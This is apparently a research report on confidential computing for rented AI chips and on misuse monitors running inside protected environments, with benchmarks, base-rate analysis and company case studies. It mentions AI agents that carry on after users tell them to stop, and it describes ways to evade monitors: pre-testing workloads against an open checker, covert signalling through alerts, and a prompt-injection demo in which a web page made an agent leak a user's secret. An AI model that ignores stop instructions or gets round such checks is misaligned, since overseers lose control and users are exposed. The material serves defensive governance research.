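The renter has an advantage over a WhatsApp user because it writes the software itself and knows what should be running. But it would face the same problem with settings and hardware tables, which the provider supplies to the virtual machine. Before the renter can treat the measurement as complete, it has to find everything the provider feeds into the virtual machine and either have it measured or treat it as potentially hostile.

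### How far large clouds control their own attestation

Confidential computing is meant to let customers use a cloud without having to trust its provider. In early 2025, Eisoldt and colleagues tested whether this held for five services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together had 63% of the cloud market. They checked which parts of each virtual machine the hardware measured, and whether a customer could reproduce the measurement from published code.

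| Service | What the hardware measures at launch | Why the customer still has to trust the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft virtual machine (AMD) | Microsoft's firmware and support software | Both are closed source, and the customer gets a stored report instead of a new one |
| Microsoft containers, or packaged programs (AMD) | The virtual machine that hosts them; the report also carries a hash of the customer's rules | A closed-source Microsoft program enforces the rules |
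| Amazon virtual machine (AMD) | Firmware only | The firmware is open source, but Amazon modifies the operating system with a closed tool and nothing measures the result |
| Google virtual machine (AMD) | Firmware only | The firmware is closed source, and nothing measures the operating system |
| Google virtual machine (Intel) | Firmware, with later stages in the additional registers | Closed-source firmware fills the registers |

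All five services required customers to trust someone besides the chip maker. Google's Intel service came closest to removing that need in one respect, because only its measurements could identify a customer's particular virtual machine. None of the four AMD services let customers register an identity for their virtual machine before launch, so customers could not use AMD's protection against starting the wrong software.

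Eisoldt and colleagues suggest several reasons why providers keep this control, though these are conjecture. Customers may lack the technical means or resources to supply their own firmware. Some customers use confidential computing to protect their data from business partners and do not mind trusting the cloud provider. Providers may also face legal pressure, and they cite the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data that a provider holds abroad. Legal pressure is the risk the renter hopes to avoid. If a provider supplies closed firmware that runs inside the protected area, a government could in principle order the provider to change it. The measurement would change too, but a customer that relies on the provider's own list of approved measurements would have no independent way to object.

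The results may be out of date, since cloud companies change these services often and Microsoft was already working on an open-source version of its support software. The results also describe standard products, but a renter of 10,000 chips may be able to negotiate for open firmware and unmodified system images, which an ordinary customer cannot.

### What the protection costs on Blackwell chips

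In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how confidential computing affects performance on one server with Intel Xeon processors and eight Nvidia B200s. They ran each job with protection on and off, using the same disks and AI chips. Some of the models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text.

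| Job | AI chips | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, 229-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| The same model | 8 | About 3% less output |
| Answering questions, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 1 | 34–39% less output |
| Answering questions, 72-billion-parameter model, modified software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less |
| Training, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time |
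| The same training with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time |
| Training, 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 8 | 11% more time |

With confidential computing on, calculations inside the AI chip took almost no longer. The delay came when commands or data moved between chips. Each command from the host to an AI chip took about 12 microseconds longer because it had to pass through an encrypted channel. One popular program for running language models sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Bundling the commands removed most of this delay. Standard software also slowed down because it is designed to copy results back to the host while the AI chip keeps working, but the protected channel makes the chip wait.

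Software changes cannot remove the slowdown caused by encrypting NVLink, the connection between AI chips. Encryption reduced the speed of large transfers by 10–18% and made small ones take about four times as long. It slows training more than answering questions because chips have to exchange results constantly during training. The slowdown was also smaller for longer answers. With eight chips, the 229-billion-parameter model produced 14% less output when its answers were 256 tokens (small pieces of text) long, but only 1% less when they were 2,048 tokens long.

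Yin and Wang found the same pattern on B300s. Matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI models, ran at 99.8% of normal speed, while most models answering questions at full load produced 13–27% less output with standard software. For one model, changing a single setting recovered 57% of the loss. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds by default and 8.4 seconds with a redesigned loader. Most of their figures come from single runs, so the small differences are unreliable. Both pairs of researchers work for confidential-computing companies, which have an interest in showing that the slowdown is manageable, but both pairs also published the poor results for standard software.

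At the rent quoted earlier, 10,000 chips cost about $1.7 million a day. If training took 11–13% longer, as it did for two of the three training jobs on the B200s, each day's worth of work would cost about $190,000 to $220,000 more, which a company with valuable secrets might well pay.

The overhead of confidential computing when training on 1,250 servers could be much higher, because neither group measured traffic between servers. Large training runs normally send data straight from an AI chip's memory to the network card. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this route, so the data has to go through the host processor at both ends. Chip and network-card makers are working on a standard that would bring network cards into the protected area, but the equipment tested did not yet support it. The tests also left out the time to start the virtual machines and check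 their reports.

### The premises of the privacy argument

The renter can conclude that the provider will not learn its code, data or model if five premises hold:

1. The hardware works as its makers describe. The processor really keeps the hypervisor out of the protected memory, and the AI chip's firewall has no holes. Outsiders can test some of this, but Gu and colleagues could not inspect much of Nvidia's design at all.
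2. Nobody has compromised an attestation key. With a stolen key, a provider could sign a false report for a machine without any protection, and the renter would send it the model. Researchers have already extracted the secret behind these keys from an older generation of AMD processors, and the maker itself could certify a false key.
3. The measurement is complete. It covers everything that can affect the renter's secrets, including settings, hardware tables and the provider's firmware, or else the measured software checks whatever it does not cover. The WhatsApp audit and the cloud study both found failures here.
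4. Competent people have reviewed the software. They have looked for back doors and for flaws that would let an attacker in after launch, and the measurement matches the version they reviewed.
5. The software has no unprotected outlet. Gloria Z gives the example of an AI assistant that runs inside a protected environment but sends every question to a model outside it. The hardware can work perfectly while the company that operates the outside model reads everything.

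The renter has the most control over the last two, because it writes the workload and decides where its results go. It can improve the third by choosing a provider that publishes its firmware. For the hardware and the keys, it depends on the chip makers and whoever has physical access to the machines.

According to Asad and colleagues, SEV-SNP is designed on the assumption that the company operating the hypervisor may be hostile, but that whoever physically hosts the machine will not tamper with the running hardware. In a rented data centre, the same company usually does both. The renter therefore has to trust the provider's technicians not to attach equipment to the servers, even though it does not trust the provider's software.

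## Misuse checks placed inside the protected environment

The main proposal for combining privacy with misuse monitoring is to run a checking program, called an embedded monitor, beside the workload in the trusted execution environment (TEE). The renter and the provider agree on the program. It can read the workload unencrypted, while the provider cannot read the protected memory. The monitor sends the provider only a bounded signal, a report limited in advance to a few possible values.

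### From inspecting programs to monitoring AI

The idea is older than confidential AI chips. Nguyen and Ganapathy, in *EnGarde*, applied it to SGX, an earlier Intel technology that protects part of a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. They worried that a cloud customer could use the protection to hide malicious software, such as the program that controls a network of hijacked computers. A neutral third party could inspect the customer's code, but it is hard to find one that both sides accept, and a government could subpoena it. In EnGarde, an inspection program does the job instead:

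1. The provider and the customer agree on rules, and both read the inspection program's code.
2. The provider starts a fresh TEE containing the inspection program. The customer checks the hardware's signed report to confirm that it is the right one.
3. The customer sends its own program over an encrypted connection. The inspection program converts it into readable instructions and compares them with the rules.
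4. If the customer's program passes, the provider receives that verdict and a list of the memory pages that hold code. The provider's operating system then locks those pages, so the customer cannot add or change code later.

The customer can also run the inspection program on its own code, so it would notice if the provider accused it falsely. In *Confidential Attestation* (2020), a public checking program similarly verifies private code, for example when several banks want to jointly calculate a credit score without revealing their data or formulas. The inspection code in *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) returns only one bit.

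EnGarde checked the form of a program once, before it ran, for example to see whether it contained required security checks. AI monitoring has to continue while the program runs, because the same model can answer a harmless question and then a dangerous one. Gloria Z suggests routing all use of a model through access controls, a tamper-evident log and safety classifiers, which are programs that label content as permitted or prohibited. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for governance features in chips, lists such safeguards among the things an outsider might want to verify about a model in use.

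For the 10,000 rented chips, the monitor would be part of the software that the processor measures at launch. The renter would release its keys only if the measurement matched the agreed version. The provider could check the same signed report to confirm that the monitor was there. The argument that this satisfies both sides has four premises:

1. The monitor can read everything relevant, and the workload cannot bypass it or switch it off.
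2. It can distinguish prohibited use from permitted use.
3. Both sides can review its code without making it useless.
4. Its signals reveal little about the renter's work.

Even if all four are true, the provider has evidence only about virtual machines that run the monitor. It would still have to account for any undeclared machines.

### What the monitor can read

A renter administers its own virtual machine, so it could stop a monitor that ran there as an ordinary program. The launch measurement would still show that the monitor was present, but as Gloria Z points out, the presence of a program does not guarantee that it will run. The monitor therefore has to start before the workload and control the workload's access to the outside.

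In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system of this kind for AI agents, programs that use a language model and tools to carry out tasks. A publicly available checking program surrounds the developer's private agent and handles all its inputs, outputs and tool calls. Verification detected every change the researchers made to the checking program, the signed report and the agent's answer. But the private agent enters the TEE after the hardware has taken its measurement, and if it could run any command there, it might get around the checks. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions for a model, without executable code. That restriction may suit a chatbot developer, but not a renter that wants the chips to run its own code.

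Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, addressed a similar gap with a monitor that runs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. Before an agent starts work, a separate planning model turns the user's request into a list of expected steps, applicable laws and permitted system calls (requests to the operating system, for example to open a file). The monitor blocks any step the agent proposes that does not match this list. In 100 test cases involving forbidden system calls, the monitor alone stopped 74%. It caught every call that went through it, but it could not inspect calls that a tool made while already running. Restrictions in the operating system stopped the other 26%.

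Intel's signed report does not directly show that those restrictions are in place. Duddu and colleagues propose recording them in one of Intel's additional registers but have not yet done so. They also assume a weaker opponent than the provider may face. Their threat model assumes that attackers can only plant malicious instructions in outside material, such as a web page the agent reads, and that the agent uses standard models from trusted sources. A renter trying to defeat the monitor would also control the code and the models.

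Monitoring is also harder at scale because each monitor reads only its own virtual machine, while a large training run covers all 1,250. Harmful use of a model may also become clear only over several conversations, which is why OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes checking related interactions together. To recognise such patterns, monitors on different servers would have to share information, and both sides would have to review the software that shares it.

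### Whether the monitor can recognise prohibited use

If the renter uses a model that the provider supplies, the monitor has a fairly well-defined task, because the questions and answers are mostly in ordinary language and the provider knows what the model can do. Classifiers for this purpose exist, and researchers can measure their errors, which vary greatly between classifiers. Jin and colleagues tested one with 8 billion parameters on a public set of messages to a chatbot. It caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of its warnings were correct.

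A language model can do better on a narrow legal question. KNOX uses one to judge whether an agent's disclosure of personal data complies with European data-protection law or American medical-privacy law. With three agents, the judge blocked 82% to 100% of violations and allowed 90% to 96% of lawful disclosures. Duddu and colleagues wrote the lawful and unlawful cases to differ only in whether the recipient was permitted and whether the person had consented. The judge therefore had the decisive facts, which a monitor looking for cyberattacks would often lack.

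When the renter runs its own code, the monitor has to interpret programs, model weights and data in formats the renter chose. Training consists largely of matrix multiplication, whether the finished model will recommend shoes or search for security holes. No published classifier can take arbitrary code, models and data and determine what the work is for.

Some of this difficulty is mathematical. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can correctly answer a nontrivial question about what programs do for every program. Inspectors avoid this problem by accepting only programs in a form they can analyse. EnGarde, for example, does not accept code disguised to hinder analysis. A provider could impose similar restrictions on renters, but stricter restrictions would let fewer renters use their existing software.

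*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies a related obstacle: even if chips certify which model and data they used, somebody may have disguised the model or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that detailed verification of a workload is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", though confidential computing is getting closer to making it possible. With an embedded monitor, the provider does not need to observe the customer's code or data, but some person or program still needs to understand them.

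The monitor is more useful for an activity rule, because classifying a workload requires much less judgement about purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) separates classifying a workload, for example as training or as ordinary use of a finished model, from detailed checks on its data. If a renter relied on the American exemption for recommender systems, the monitor could report whether the chips ran anything other than an approved recommender. The provider could learn little from it about whether a new general-purpose model was meant for espionage.

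### Reviewing the code without making it useless

The provider reviews the monitor to confirm that it detects misuse, while the renter reviews it to confirm that it cannot copy the model. The renter can check this most easily with the complete code, but it could then also test its workload against the monitor in private before starting. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could do the same with their open checking program. They therefore describe their signed evidence as proof that the check ran, and say that nobody should advertise it as proof of safety.

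Keeping part of the monitor secret would make such preparation harder. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that had to protect secrets on both sides. Google did not want to hand over the model, and the testers did not want Google to see their questions, which covered subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The model and the questions both went into a confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU.

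In the researchers' design, either party may hide sections of its code from the other, but the hidden sections can call only functions on an agreed list, which do ordinary calculations and cannot send data outside. The other party can therefore confirm that the hidden code will not leak its secrets without learning exactly what the code calculates. A similar guarantee about a partly secret monitor would be valuable to the renter. A guarantee of this kind about the renter's code would not help the provider much, since harmful and harmless models can use the same permitted calculations.

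The Gemini test did not achieve all of this. The model depended on Google's own functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much work, so the testers could not inspect all the code or check it against the list. AVERI, the institute that ran part of the evaluation, knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system from its public source, because Google's build process used secret signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The testers therefore had to trust the company whose model they were testing. Trask and colleagues plan to address these weaknesses. They also found that legal agreements and code review held the project back more than hardware speed did.

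A monitor for the renter's own software would need at least as much review, and each update would need further review. The slowdown from running it is less of a problem. KNOX's record-keeping and signatures added less than 1% to each task's running time, although this figure excludes the time the judge model takes to produce a decision.

### How much a bounded signal can reveal

Suppose the monitor can report eight categories of misuse at four levels of severity. Each alert then has 8 × 4 = 32 (2⁵) possible values, so it can carry at most 5 bits of information. 1,000 alerts can carry at most 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes, which is about a hundred words of plain text. A model with 120 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 240 gigabytes, nearly 400 million times as much.

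The limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. A 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, so 625 bytes could hold 19 of them, and a single key might unlock the entire model. The renter has to review the monitor's code to confirm that it never puts secrets such as keys into its alerts, since limiting the signal's size cannot guarantee this.

The 5-bit figure also leaves out what the provider can learn from an alert's timing or from the absence of an alert. If every monitor reports once an hour, with "nothing found" as a 33rd possible value, the calculation can include both. Each report then carries at most about 5.04 bits. Over 30 days, 1,250 monitors would send 900,000 reports, which could carry at most about 570 kilobytes in total. This is still far too little for a large model, but it could hold a substantial amount of source code. Nguyen and Ganapathy explicitly left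 such hidden communication to future research.

An alert can matter a lot even if it contains very little data. "Cyberattack, highest severity" takes only 5 bits, but it could lead a provider to end the contract or a government to open an investigation. A series of accurate low-severity alerts about biology might reveal to a competitor that the renter had started a new project.

### CORDE: a record of everything that leaves

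*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) presents CORDE, a system designed to let the data's owner find out exactly what left the TEE, who received it and why. CORDE does not try to limit how much information leaves.

CORDE's rule is "confine or declare". Anything derived from a user's data, including summaries, search queries and safety reports, must stay inside the confidential virtual machine unless the system first records a declaration of its exact contents, its recipient and a stated reason. An encrypted answer that goes only to the user does not count as a disclosure.

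The AI model and the agent's software run in one TEE, and the log of declarations runs in another. Before sending anything outside, the agent's software submits a declaration to the log and waits for confirmation that the entry is permanent. The log numbers each user's entries consecutively. When a user requests their entries, the log signs the latest number together with a random number supplied by the user, so the user can detect a missing entry or an old copy of the list.

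A provider could defeat a separate log by running two and showing the user the clean one, since both could run the correct software and pass attestation. CORDE prevents this by giving each log its own secret key and tying the AI service to one log's public key. The user checks that public key before submitting data and again when reading the entries.

The agent's software also has to be unable to send data by another route. CORDE labels all data with the user it came from, and its outlets to the network accept only data with a confirmed declaration. A tool checks the program beforehand for other ways out, and it took less than eight minutes to check more than 41,000 basic operations, including those in outside software libraries. The analysis did not cover some components, such as the program that runs the language model, so reviewers have to check those separately.

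In their threat model, Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider would look at private data if nobody could notice, but would avoid anything that left evidence for users to find. A provider could, for example, declare a message in a code that only it could read, but they assume it would not, because the suspicious entry would remain in the log. They trust the hardware, its makers, the reviewers of the software and the system that identifies users. They exclude leaks through timing or the processor's internal behaviour, and whatever a recipient does with the data afterwards. CORDE cannot guarantee that the log will stay available.

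The researchers tested CORDE on Microsoft's cloud with an Nvidia H100 and a model of 32 billion parameters. The agent attempted 723 tasks in simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify and made an average of 18.5 outside calls per task. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, which added up to 0.8 seconds per task, or 0.52% of the total time. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 seconds without it, an increase of 0.44%. All 13,402 calls that the outside services received matched entries in the log. The agent completed only 13% of its tasks both with and without CORDE, and it took the same actions in both cases.

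A log of this kind would show the renter every alert that a monitor had sent to the provider. The renter could then look for unexpected reports, but would find them only after the monitor had sent them. The prospect of discovery may deter a provider that depends on its reputation, as the researchers assume. That assumption is weaker for a foreign renter, because an intelligence service that compels the provider to cooperate may not care about the provider's reputation.

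CORDE does not help the provider decide whether the renter's work is permitted. It also does not limit how much a long series of alerts can reveal, which Shiina and colleagues call an open issue for systems that send bounded safety signals.

### False alarms and the problem of judging them

Most alerts would be false if misuse were rare, even with an apparently accurate monitor. Suppose 1 job in 10,000 is misuse, where a job might be one request to a model, and the monitor detects 95% of misuse but wrongly flags 1% of innocent jobs. In a million jobs, it flags 95 of the 100 cases of misuse and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent jobs. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or 0.94%, are true.

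The same calculation works with the error rates of the two published checkers. The classifier's published results imply that about 23% of its test messages were unsafe and that it flagged 11% of the safe ones. Its warnings were correct 59% of the time, but that rate would have been lower if fewer of the messages had been unsafe.

| Checker | Misuse detected | Innocent jobs flagged | Alerts per million jobs | Alerts that are true |
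|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example monitor | 95% | 1% | 10,094 | 0.94% |
| Judge of privacy-law cases, best result | 100% | 4% | 40,096 | 0.25% |
| Content classifier with 8 billion parameters | 54% | 11% | 110,043 | 0.05% |

The last two rows are only illustrative, since neither test used a renter's real workload and the judge's result comes from a small set of cases. For half of the example monitor's alerts to be correct, it could flag at most about 1 in 10,500 innocent jobs.

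Gloria Z suggests sending flagged material to a second private AI system for a decision. If the second system had the same error rates as the example monitor and made its mistakes independently, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, raising the share of true alerts to 47%. But both systems would probably misclassify many of the same cases, such as legitimate security research, so the improvement would be smaller.

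The provider could also ignore individual alerts and watch only the total. Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators could approve an AI agent if the monitor blocked less than a set share of its actions. But the total would not reveal rare misuse. A million innocent jobs would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and chance alone would typically shift that number by about 100 in either direction. If 100 of the jobs were misuse, the expected total would rise by only 94.

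Someone therefore has to judge individual alerts. The renter can read the content, but it has an interest in calling every alert false. The provider has less reason to excuse the renter, apart from the fees it earns, but it receives only each alert's category and severity. OpenAI lets customers investigate alerts themselves and share content if they want to appeal. Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use certain models. The renter could appeal as OpenAI's customers do, but with nearly 10,000 false alarms per million jobs, it might have to reveal a lot of innocent work.

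CORDE offers one possible compromise. In a demonstration with invented data, a user asked an agent for a café's opening hours, and a malicious web page tricked the agent into leaking the user's secret. The user found the secret in the log and gave the provider a summary that omitted it. A second AI agent then read the stored conversation inside the TEE and traced the leak to an instruction on the web page. Its report to the provider, which also appeared in the log, left out the secret. This was only one demonstration, and the user wanted the investigation. A renter accused of prohibited work would want assurance that the investigating agent was fair, and the provider would want assurance that it was not easily fooled.

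A human inspector trusted by both sides could examine the disputed content, but that brings back the problem that led Nguyen and Ganapathy to reject a third party. That problem is especially difficult if the renter and the outside verifier are in rival countries. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the leader of OpenAI's team for private computing infrastructure, lists appeals as an unsolved challenge for these systems.

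### Whether embedded monitors make surveillance easier

A monitor that can search every workload for weapons research could also search for political dissent. Once governments require monitors on all rented AI chips, they may only need to change the list of prohibited subjects. Gloria Z considers the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible failures. But she argues that embedded monitors could prevent misuse without anyone collecting people's conversations, and that outsiders could use the same methods to check that a government is not using AI for surveillance.

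The main technical reply to the surveillance objection is that nobody could change the monitor secretly. New code would change the measurement, and the renter's key service would then not release the model. If the provider also had to publish every approved version in a public log, it could not easily give one customer a special version. Trask and colleagues explain that when software is reproducible, so that anyone can build an identical copy from its source code, one honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substitution.

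This reply depends on how complete the measurement is. If the monitor loads its list of prohibited subjects or its classifier after launch, someone could change what it searches for without changing the measurement. The settings file in WhatsApp's system caused a similar problem. The measurement would need to include the list and classifier, or the monitor would need to check their hashes before using them.

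A different measurement also shows only that something has changed, and reviewers would have to work out what. They may find it hard to predict how a classifier made of billions of numbers will behave. Forms of misuse change, so legitimate updates would be frequent, and each would produce a new measurement. If the renter had to review a new version every week, it might start approving them without looking closely.

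The measurement does not detect a monitor that was too intrusive from the beginning. A broad category such as "threats to public order" could cover both terrorism and peaceful protest, and the measurement would stay the same however the authorities used the alerts. The reply also relies on the chip makers, because if one of them certified a false key, an altered monitor could appear to be the approved one.

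Finally, the renter might notice a change but have no power to refuse it. If the law required every provider in a country to install the new monitor, the renter would have to either release its keys and accept the surveillance or withhold them and lose the use of the 10,000 chips.

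## How AI companies combine private processing with misuse checks

OpenAI and Anthropic run the closest systems to an embedded monitor, which check business customers' AI conversations for misuse without requiring company staff to read them. Both companies rent out access to a model rather than machines. They choose the model, write the software around it and receive every request at their own interface, while the customer supplies only questions, documents and other material for the model to work on. A renter of 10,000 chips would also bring its own model and code, so OpenAI and Anthropic are testing private misuse checks on a much easier case.

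### Why one request at a time is not enough

Many business customers use AI models under zero data retention (ZDR), which means the AI company does not keep their requests or the model's answers after processing them. Software can still check each exchange as it happens, but it can't compare that exchange with later ones because the company keeps no record of it.

Both companies decided in 2026 that this left too much undetected. Axios published an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an ordinary security researcher, but together they may point to a planned attack. OpenAI also wants to catch people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and AI agents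 that continue after the user tells them to stop.

Anthropic's first approach was to retain data for 30 days, a policy it introduced with its Claude Fable 5 model. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, its September 2026 announcement, explains that the company did this because the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved stolen login details. Requests made with a bank's stolen login details appear to come from the bank until somebody compares them with the bank's usual requests.

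Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it warned of "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. OpenAI announced an alternative about a week later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win customers unhappy with Anthropic's change.

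Anthropic reports that those customers generally accepted the security argument, but that many in regulated industries found retention difficult to accommodate. A company that gives its data to a new "trusted data vendor" may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts. Strict rules also govern who may see legally privileged documents, non-public information or reports on drug safety. A bank's own reviewers already have the training and clearance to read such material, unlike an AI company's staff.

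These objections are about where the data is stored and which people read it. The customers mostly did not mind an AI company's software reading their data, since the model has to read it anyway. The renter in the running example has no such reason to let a provider's software read its work.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. It looks for patterns across related exchanges, so someone has to store them. In ZDR deployments, the customer stores the content on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which it stores the content, but the customer controls the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy.

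In Enterprise Key Management, an older OpenAI service, OpenAI generates a data key to encrypt the content, and the customer's own key service holds a master key that protects the data key. Someone who stole the stored files could not read them, and the customer could prevent future access by withdrawing the master key. But the keys cannot protect the text during a safety check, because the software has to decrypt it first. Private Safety Processing may handle its keys differently, but it also has to decrypt text before checking it.

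Confidential computing could solve this problem, because the customer's key service could release a key only to a machine whose signed report showed that it was running the agreed safety software. But OpenAI's August announcement did not mention attestation or trusted execution environments (TEEs). It said that staff would have no access to the content during the automated review, and customers had to take its word for that. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and The Next Web pointed out in August that outsiders could not check the claim until then. Even with the white paper, outsiders could only judge the design, and they would need attestation or an inspection to confirm that the running system follows it.

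When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI then decides whether to act against the customer, and could restrict it without anyone at the company having read the flagged exchange. The customer can look up the exchange in its own records and may share it with OpenAI to appeal, explain legitimate work or help investigate confirmed abuse. Since most alerts are likely to be false when misuse is rare, customers may often have to choose between giving up some privacy and leaving a mistake uncorrected.

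US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as possible examples and has people review them, even for ZDR customers. Other AI companies have the same duty. This affects any design that promises complete secrecy, because content can't be reported unless there is a way for it to leave the system. In a TEE, the code that sends it out would have to be part of the measured software, so the renter could find it before releasing its keys. A disclosure log such as CORDE's could record each use.

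OpenAI also limits who gets this much privacy. ZDR for GPT-6 Astra is open only to eligible business customers that OpenAI approves and that access the model through its programming interface. OpenAI is willing to serve these customers without keeping their conversations even though Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer versions of ChatGPT.

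### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 companies, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of a security group for large banks helped set the requirements. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the group's chief executive said they had defined who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look at the data.

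In the resulting system, customers can keep the records in their own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen login details. One bank quoted in the announcement said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The software sends its warnings directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

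Customers choose separately whether to store the data themselves, whether to manage the keys, and whether to replace human review by Anthropic's employees with fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but a customer that stores its own data pays its cloud company for storage, reading and writing, and outgoing data. The fee for outgoing data suggests at least some of the content travels to Anthropic's systems for analysis. The customer's access records could show when the software read a file and how much data it took, but not what happened to the data afterwards.

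The Stack notes that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Anthropic no longer holds the data but can still search it. This preserves the main benefit of the 30-day rule, though how much history the software can compare now depends partly on the customer's retention policy.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic weakened its own safeguard by offering eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. In August it had called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. By that argument, it would be less able to detect such attacks through these customers' accounts. It may have considered the risk acceptable because it knew who these customers were.

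The new system was meant to be broadly available in autumn 2026. Anthropic's sign-up form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, warns that applying does not guarantee access. On 26 November, a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), still described the rollout as gradual and gave the same target.

Neither company says in its announcement whether its software compares records from different customers. Each customer's data may now be in a separate account under separate keys, so a comparison would need access to several accounts. A pattern inside one bank is easier to find than one spread across two unrelated firms. Providers would have similar difficulty detecting a training run split between them.

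### Protecting a request while the model works on it

Keys and storage rules protect a conversation after it has ended. But while the model is writing an answer, ordinary servers run by the AI company hold the request and the answer in readable form. Private Inference, which OpenAI began testing with a small group of customers in late November 2026, is meant to protect the conversation during this stage.

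OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the test on 25 November. According to the Chinese report, which cites OpenAI's product page, the product combines confidential computing with strict, verifiable controls to isolate customers' data while the model runs. It is in alpha, an early trial stage, and has no published price. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the processing happens in "attested confidential environments" whose security others can verify independently. OpenAI has given no date for general release and is still adding the computing capacity it needs.

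Private Inference and Private Safety Processing are the two parts of a package called Private Intelligence. If the safety software runs inside protected hardware along with the model, the two parts could form something close to an embedded monitor. If it runs on ordinary servers, the content would become readable again as soon as the check began.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes how to run a trained model inside a TEE. It distinguishes the model's owner, the user whose data the model processes, and the company that supplies the machines. The model and the user's data must be unencrypted during the computation, because methods that compute on encrypted data are still too slow for large models.

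A system can protect the user's data, the model or both, but each needs its own design. For the data, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an optional safeguard that lets the user verify which software is running and audit where it sends the data, to make sure that it does not save or copy anything. Without this safeguard, the hardware may still keep the machines' owner out, but the user has to trust the model's owner. A customer of OpenAI's Private Inference would need such an audit before concluding that OpenAI cannot read its requests. A signed report only identifies the program, so an independent reviewer would have to examine the program itself, and might not get to see all the code, as happened in the Gemini test.

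The white paper's measures for protecting the model draw on recommendations by RAND, an American research institute, for securing dangerous models against state-backed thieves. RAND recommends a TEE that resists physical attacks, keys that the TEE generates and keeps inside it, and code that is specified, audited and signed in advance. A renter that fears a foreign intelligence service needs the same protection. It is doubtful that current hardware can provide it, since AMD's design assumes that the machine's host will not physically tamper with it.

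The choice of hardware also affects where a misuse monitor can run. In one arrangement in the white paper, the host processor passes encrypted data to the AI chip, and only the chip can decrypt it. The user has to trust less software this way, but a monitor on the host could not read the data. The other arrangement, which Nvidia's H100 uses, puts a second TEE on the host processor, where a monitor can read requests before they reach the AI chip.

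### Which claims rest on hardware

| System | Who can read the content | Who receives the alert | What outsiders can verify | Patterns across requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | The customer and Anthropic | Anthropic | Little, because Anthropic holds the data | Yes, across sessions and accounts |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer and Anthropic's software; no Anthropic staff if the customer chooses fully automated review | The customer | The customer can check access to its own storage; the announcement offers no hardware proof | Yes, across sessions and accounts |
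| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer and OpenAI's software; staff only for suspected child abuse images | OpenAI gets the category and severity, and the customer gets the full alert | The customer can check its own storage and keys; the August announcement offers no hardware proof | Yes, across related exchanges |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | The customer and the software in the TEE | Private Safety Processing supplies the alerts | Signed hardware reports, according to OpenAI | Only through Private Safety Processing |

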